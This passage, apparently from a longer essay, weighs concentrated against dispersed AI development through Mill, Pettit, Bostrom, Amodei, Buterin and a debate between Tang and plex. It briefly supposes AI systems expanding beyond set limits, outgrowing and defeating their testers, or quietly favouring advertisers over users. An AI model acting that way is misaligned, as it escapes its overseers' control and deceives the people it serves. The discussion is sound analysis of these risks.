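| Scaling-first path | Survival, political freedom, a fair share of the benefits | Few developers, guarded weights, a lead over authoritarian states |

Most people in either camp would accept everything in the first column. They disagree about which is most at risk and how much of one they would give up for another.

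### Whose values should AI follow?

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Duettmann asked "What are we aligning to?", because people want different things from AI. Suppose two families each ask an AI system whether to keep a dying relative on a ventilator. One family thinks every extra week of life is precious, and the other cares most about avoiding pain. If the system applied a single view of a good death to both, it would impose it on one of them.

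Value pluralism is the position that there are several real goods, which can conflict and can't be measured on a common scale. Isaiah Berlin's best-known example was the conflict between liberty and equality. In Duettmann's more practical version, societies have mostly worked by letting people with different values live side by side and cooperate, without making them all agree. She also thinks nobody is likely to pick the right values for everyone on the first attempt.

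But people can't live side by side with a group that wants to kill them, so a pluralist society needs limits, and whoever sets the limits imposes some values on everyone. Duettmann answers that people would have to agree on far less than a complete moral code. Many parties could agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to develop, then use cryptographic monitoring to enforce the agreement on one another. The two families could both support a ban on engineered plagues but might still disagree about harder cases, such as whether anyone may create software that can suffer.

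Pluralism doesn't obviously require many developers either. One company could let each family choose the values its AI system follows, though the company could also take that choice away.

### Lock-in and moral learning

Lock-in happens when one set of values or rulers becomes practically impossible to change. It would be terrible if the values were cruel, but John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives a reason to fear it even when the values seem good. Mill wanted people to try different "experiments of living" because we learn which ways of life are worthwhile partly by seeing how they turn out. Duettmann describes history similarly, with separate groups developing new norms that later mix. If the rulers of 1800 had been able to fix their values forever, slavery would still be legal in much of the world.

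Human extinction would end moral learning, and gradual disempowerment could end it too. People learn from experiments in living only if they can compare the results and choose among them. Under gradual disempowerment, the norms that survived would be those that helped firms and states compete, whether or not anyone thought them better.

A defender of Mill can reply that societies should protect the process of learning more firmly than any particular answer. Free elections, open criticism and the right to leave help people correct mistakes. Mill also allowed society to restrain conduct that harms others, so he would not have defended an experiment that might kill everyone. His argument is strong against a permanent ruler, but it does not establish a right to build whatever one likes.

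### Freedom from even a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defines freedom as the absence of domination. A person is unfree if someone else can interfere in their life at will, even if no one ever does. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but he has to stay in his master's favour, and the master can always change his mind. By this definition, people who depended on one company's AI would be unfree if the company could cut any of them off whenever it liked, however generous it was.

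In *d/acc*, Buterin uses the older distinction between negative and positive freedom. Negative freedom is the absence of interference from other people, governments or superintelligent machines. Positive freedom is having the knowledge and resources to shape one's own life. But his demand for technology that keeps people safe whether or not good people are in charge is close to Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination.

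Dispersing dangerous technology could increase domination. If a thousand people can each start a plague, each has power over everyone else's life. By Pettit's definition, that power is domination even if most of them would never use it.

Pettit would reply that laws don't dominate people who share control of them on equal terms. A government could therefore restrict dangerous laboratories without dominating anyone, as long as citizens could challenge its decisions and replace it. This answers the objection but weakens the link between freedom and the number of developers, because one AI project under effective public control might leave people freer than thirty unaccountable companies.

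### Paretotopia

Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller developed the idea of a "Paretotopia", which Duettmann calls a utopia of utopias. A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. In a Paretotopia, people, and perhaps AI systems, would move from one improvement to the next without having to share goals. According to Duettmann, Drexler is hopeful because automation could create so much wealth that cooperating becomes attractive even on imperfect terms.

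For example, suppose two parties each own half of the world's wealth and value every doubling of their wealth equally. Each could either share the growth or try to seize everything.

| Growth in total wealth | Each party's wealth after sharing | Winner's wealth after seizing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times the present amount | 2.2 times |
| 100-fold | 100 times | 200 times |

Seizing everything adds one doubling, whether growth is 10% or 100-fold. That doubling is worth about seven times the gain from sharing when growth is 10%. When growth is 100-fold, it is worth only about 15% of that gain, so someone offered that much for cooperating has little reason to risk a fight.

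The argument fails for a ruler who cares about being stronger than a rival, because 100-fold growth on both sides leaves their relative strength unchanged. A person who has nothing may also still have nothing after a Pareto improvement. Amodei raises another problem in *The Adolescence of Technology*. If AI systems become thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny costs of dealing with people could make it pointless to trade with them.

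Rapid growth does make it easier to be generous. If total wealth grew 100-fold, 1% of it would equal everything the world owns today. But someone would still have to choose, or be forced, to hand over that 1%. Duettmann accepts that building suitable institutions will take a lot of trial and error, and that there isn't much time.

### Preventing irreversible catastrophe

The scaling-first camp often gives priority to preventing harm that cannot be undone. Survivors of most disasters can rebuild and learn from their mistakes, but extinction would leave nobody to pursue any other value. Survival therefore matters both for its own sake and as a means to everything else.

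In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies with mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the materials would have been almost impossible, and sooner or later the secret would have got out.

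The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns.

- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national interests are at stake.

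- People and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. If more than one person in a million wanted such destruction, which he finds plausible, there would be over 8,000 of them today. The threat of punishment wouldn't deter them, so the police would have to stop them before they attacked. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI systems check the recordings for signs of an attack. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

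Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis is about technology in general, not how many companies should build AI. It would support limits on open weights if a published model could let a novice make a pandemic virus, because the model would be much like Szilard's glass and battery.

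Bostrom himself raises the most serious objection to the remedy, a danger he had already seen in a singleton. If people with a harmful ideology captured a world government, they might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way, which is the loss Mill feared. Buterin, who discusses the tag scenario, blames centralised judgement for the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

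One reply is that waiting for a clear danger may not work. The United States and the Soviet Union knew for decades that they could destroy each other, yet achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom also describes much narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Such measures protect against some dangers without putting a camera on everyone. The case for going further depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, which nobody knows.

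### Keeping authoritarian states from leading

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in one country. His argument for keeping that country from being an autocracy has four steps:

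1. AI could give dictators the unquestioning obedience that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, and make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow.

2. Each generation of AI can help to build the next, so an early lead could grow.

3. An autocracy in front might come to dominate other countries. Even if several powers balanced one another, each could still oppress its own people.

4. Democracies should therefore deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, and spend some of the extra time building AI more carefully.

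Amodei considers the Chinese Communist Party the most serious threat, followed by democracies themselves, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He would let democracies use AI for defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He wants to rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda completely. Autonomous weapons are a harder case for him because democracies may need them, but they could also let a handful of people run an army.

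*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that autocracy is an internal feature of a country, so it doesn't show that the country threatens others, and that it would be better to ask whether the country is aggressive. Amodei himself says that Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression in China.

Amodei could reply that a decisive lead would let any government attack others at little risk, so its past restraint might not last. He could also reply that the repression of more than a billion people is a great evil even if nobody abroad suffers. But the first reply applies to democracies as well. The second supports chip controls only if they weaken repression, and Amodei notes that China already uses AI for surveillance.

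Buterin objects that export controls depend on trusting one's own side but not the other. If the world has to limit AI, he would rather the limits apply equally to everyone. Amodei accepts part of this. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it, and he admits that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. The duty he argues for therefore makes sense only for a country whose courts and voters can still restrain its government. Both men want to prevent domination, but Amodei worries most about a foreign autocracy, while Buterin worries about anyone who gets far enough ahead to dominate others.

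### Stewards who share the benefits

Some people in the scaling-first camp think a few accountable companies could create enormous wealth and share it fairly. Amodei suggests AI might make economies grow 10–20% a year, and imagines AI and chip companies together being worth about $30 trillion. He wants progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and Amodei says the industry's leaders should be willing to give away power too.

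People promised a share of the money still depend on the donor's goodwill, as they would on a kind master's. They can't demand the money, and the donor decides what counts as a good cause. Critics also doubt that Anthropic is a neutral steward. The Decoder reports that some accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps the US immigration service track migrants. Amodei himself doubts that ordinary corporate governance is good enough for AI companies.

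Taxes are a better answer to the objection than donations, because the law can force a company to pay. It may also be easier to tax five large companies than thousands of small ones. Having many developers wouldn't guarantee fair shares either, since free models benefit people with chips and technical skills more than others.

Taxes depend on a government willing to collect them. Amodei worries that governments may stop listening to people whose work the economy no longer needs. He also thinks the financial ties between technology companies and the US government already create bad incentives. Whether voters can still overrule the stewards therefore matters more than how generous the stewards are.

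### An illustrative choice

An example with invented numbers can show how facts and values combine. Suppose that the only possible disasters are catastrophe and tyranny, that they can't both happen, and that all futures that avoid both are equally good.

| | Risk of catastrophe | Risk of tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 5% | 20% |
| Dispersion | 10% | 5% |

Let C be the badness of catastrophe and T the badness of tyranny. The expected badness of concentration is 0.05C + 0.20T, and that of dispersion is 0.10C + 0.05T. Dispersion is better if:

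0.10C + 0.05T < 0.05C + 0.20T

This simplifies to 0.05C < 0.15T, so dispersion is better if tyranny is more than a third as bad as catastrophe. If C is 100 and T is 10, concentration scores 7 and dispersion 10.5, so concentration is better. If T is 50 instead, concentration scores 15 and dispersion 12.5, so dispersion is better.

The four percentages are factual estimates, although nobody knows how to measure them well. How bad tyranny is compared with catastrophe is mainly a value judgement. Factual disagreements can matter just as much. For example, if strong courts cut the risk of tyranny under concentration from 20% to 10%, dispersion is better only if tyranny is worse than catastrophe. Doubling the risk of catastrophe under dispersion to 20% instead has the same effect.

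The comparison between tyranny and catastrophe also depends on a factual question, how long the tyranny would last. Suppose a permanent tyranny scores 50 and one that falls within a generation scores 5. If half of tyrannies are permanent, the average score for tyranny, T, is 27.5 and concentration is better. If 80% are permanent, T is 41 and dispersion is better. Two people with the same values could therefore make opposite choices if they disagree about how likely a tyranny is to be permanent.

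The meaning of "catastrophe" matters as well. Extinction is far worse than the deaths of 15% of the world's people, from which humanity might recover. Someone could reasonably rank permanent tyranny between the two.

The principle most often used to defend having few developers is that avoiding irreversible disasters matters most. It could also favour having many, because permanent tyranny is irreversible too. In the example, concentration halves the risk of catastrophe. But if every tyranny were permanent, the total risk of an irreversible disaster would be 25% under concentration and 15% under dispersion.

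### From "likely" to "good", and from "good" to "likely"

It is a mistake to argue that something is good because it is likely or has always happened. Amodei comes close to this mistake but doesn't make it when he writes of powerful AI that "its creation was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". He uses this claim to argue that nobody can stop AI, and he calls the situation a trap. The weakness in his argument is that even if AI was bound to arrive eventually, governments might still be able to delay it by ten years.

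On the decentralised side, Duettmann says that giving one actor stable control of the world would be "quite ignorant of how we have evolved pluralistically". But pluralism's long history doesn't make it good, since war has a long history too. Her better reason is that a single attempt to choose everyone's values would probably go wrong.

The reverse mistake is to expect something because it would be good. Amodei suggests that the AI age could lead to the conclusion that democracy is "the only viable form of government if humanity is to have a good future". Taken literally, this is a claim about what a good future requires. But he compares autocracy to feudalism, which became unworkable with the industrial revolution, and the comparison makes the claim sound like a forecast, even though his own essay argues that AI would make autocracy easier to maintain.

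Duettmann hopes for personal AI negotiators and says "Nothing's stopping us from creating these types of entities", though she adds that it will take some intention. But a company might earn more from an assistant that quietly favoured its advertisers. All four quotations come with a hedge or a separate reason, so none is a clear case of either mistake.

Forecasts can legitimately affect what people ought to do, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. They can also make themselves come true, since no government will slow down if each believes its rivals never will. Amodei calls the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, but the same could be true of his own belief that substantially slowing AI is untenable. The Foresight Institute separated what could happen from what should happen when it published a scenario of a d/acc future. It asked what conditions would make that future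 plausible, without presenting it as the one outcome everyone should prefer.

### Tang and plex on how minds develop

Audrey Tang and plex discussed many of these values in a 2025 conversation. Tang is a former digital minister of Taiwan who supports Buterin's programme, and plex is the online name of someone with about ten years' experience in AI safety. They both wanted a stable system that would prevent terrible outcomes and leave people free to flourish. They disagreed about how to build one, largely because they had different expectations of how AI systems would develop.

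Tang would begin with today's technology, with communities gaining control over the algorithms that recommend posts and videos and then using them to cooperate better. Later they would create "Kamis", local AI stewards that each look after one community and have no goals beyond it. This would protect many ways of life without a central ruler.

The Kamis worried plex, who thinks a capable system with some ability to change itself will tend to become more capable and influential, so a limited steward might not stay limited. Companies would also earn more from AI systems with fewer limits, and those that spent less on looking after people would gradually outcompete the others. A rule that each system must support 100,000 people would only lead to the cheapest support that met the rule. plex thinks diversity can survive only if the most powerful systems share a commitment to protecting people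 and act together against any that break it.

Tang replied that safe, limited systems could be profitable too, and that the Montreal Protocol had forced companies to develop alternatives to ozone-damaging chemicals. But plex thought AI was far more valuable than those chemicals, so the pressure to cheat would be much greater. Evidence could narrow this factual disagreement. Tang hoped simulations of competing groups of agents would help, but plex warned that small experiments may not show what a system will do once it is powerful enough to defeat the people testing it.

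Their disagreement about local morality was similar. Tang thinks it is fairly easy to settle what is right within a small community, and that communities can then negotiate at the next level up. According to plex, every local decision could look good while the whole system went badly wrong, as when cells grow into a cancer. Two people who want the same result could disagree about whether good local decisions produce a good whole, because that depends on how the communities and their AI systems affect one another.

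Even if Tang and plex agreed on every fact, they might still disagree about how much human values should change. Tang proposed letting people's wishes blend over time through cooperation, and plex asked whether the world this produced after 200 years would horrify someone alive today. Tang answered that people from 200 years ago would find our world strange too. plex thought the blended future could be much more alien than that, unless it firmly protected individual agency and human values. Accepting Mill's argument for moral learning means accepting that our descendants may reject some of our values, but the argument doesn't establish how much change we should consider a loss.
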